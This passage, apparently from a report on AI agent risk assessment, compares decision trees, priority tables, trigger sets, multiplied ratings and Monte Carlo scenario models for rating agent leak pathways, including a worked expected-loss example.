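The groups are defined by combinations of answers. Three of the questions cover whether an attacker can work over a network, needs no existing access and needs no help from a user. A flaw gets the highest level on these questions only if all three are true. A flaw that meets two of them is in a different group, and the experts don't have to make the gap between groups the same size everywhere.

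Security teams also use decision trees. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed one such method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, an analyst answers four questions about a flaw:

- Are attackers already exploiting it, or is there at least a public demonstration?
- Could they automate the attack?
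- Would they get partial or total control?
- How badly would it affect the organisation's work and people's wellbeing?

The answers follow one of 36 possible paths to one of four decisions, ranging from "Track" (routine monitoring) to "Act" (the most urgent). A manager who disagrees with the decision can point to the branch that led to it, which is much harder to do with a total score such as 6.5.

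In a new handbook in 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced a multiplied risk score with a table called Action Priority. Engineers used to rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products. The table instead assigns a priority to each combination and gives the most weight to severity.

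| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, fairly easy to catch | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| Minor, almost impossible to catch | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Low |

Tables still have sudden jumps. The first failure's priority would stay High with an occurrence rating of 4 but drop straight to Low at 3. An engineer who wants less work has the same reason as an agent developer to set a rating slightly too low.

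For agents, a table works best when it is small. Three yes-or-no questions about the leak pathway have eight possible sets of answers, and only one set requires controls against leaks. Of X, Y and Z, only X has that set. But nobody can judge all 531,441 profiles that ARC's twelve dimensions allow. The table's builder would have to group them first, and a bad grouping can hide a combination just as a sum can.

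### Modelling the whole scenario

A scenario model estimates how often a harm will happen and how much it will cost. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model breaks an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

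Human experts and language models simulating experts estimated what a given score on two hacking benchmarks would mean for the steps of an attack. The researchers then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw each input at random from its plausible range to produce a range of results. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets, though how it helped varied between the models.

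This approach estimates how often attacks would happen and how much loss they would cause, which capability scores don't. It can also show which step of an attack a safeguard would block. But linking a benchmark score to a real attack depends on judgement, and using a language model in place of an expert doesn't provide new evidence about what attackers do.

Uncertainty also grows quickly when uncertain inputs are multiplied. Suppose ten attackers each try 20 times a year to steal documents through an agent, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a theft costs €500,000. The expected loss is €100,000 a year. Suppose also that each of the four inputs has a 90% range from one third of its estimate to three times its estimate. If the errors are independent and spread evenly around the estimates on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the expected loss extends by a factor of $3^{\sqrt{4}}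 = 9$ in each direction, from about €11,000 to €900,000.

A tier cut-off at €50,000 would be little use for that agent. But comparisons between agents can be much more certain, because agents often share the same uncertain inputs. An agent without an outbound channel has no expected loss from this pathway, however many attackers there are. Once a company has an expected loss for each separate harm, it can also add up those losses.

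### What happens to a combination nobody thought of?

The methods differ in how much information they need, how easily someone else can check the result, and how they fail when a dangerous combination is missing.

| Method | What people have to supply | Ease of checking | Effect of a missing combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum or product for each pathway | A list of pathways, with ratings or probabilities | Easy with ratings | The harm doesn't affect the result |
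| Trigger set, such as Meta's rule | A list of forbidden combinations and yes-or-no answers | Very easy | The agent passes |
| Multiplied ratings, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's | One rating per factor | Easy to recalculate, hard to interpret | The agent gets the same score as safer agents with the same product |
| Choquet integral | Ratings and many weights | Hard | The score reflects the separate factors and may be too low |
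| Table or decision tree | Expert judgement of every group or path | Easy to follow | The agent gets the result for whichever group it falls into |
| Scenario model | Frequencies, probabilities and losses | Possible but laborious | The harm adds nothing to the expected loss |

Trigger sets and small tables seem the most practical choice for a company with few incident records, since they need neither probabilities nor dozens of weights. But a clean result can mean either that the agent is safe or that nobody has listed the problem. A scenario model also has this weakness, and people can overlook it more easily because the model's figures look precise.

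A company can keep its list up to date by checking the combinations that each change adds. If an agent with 11 permissions is given a twelfth, the only new combinations are those that include the twelfth. These include 11 pairs and 55 groups of three, which a security team could review before switching the permission on.
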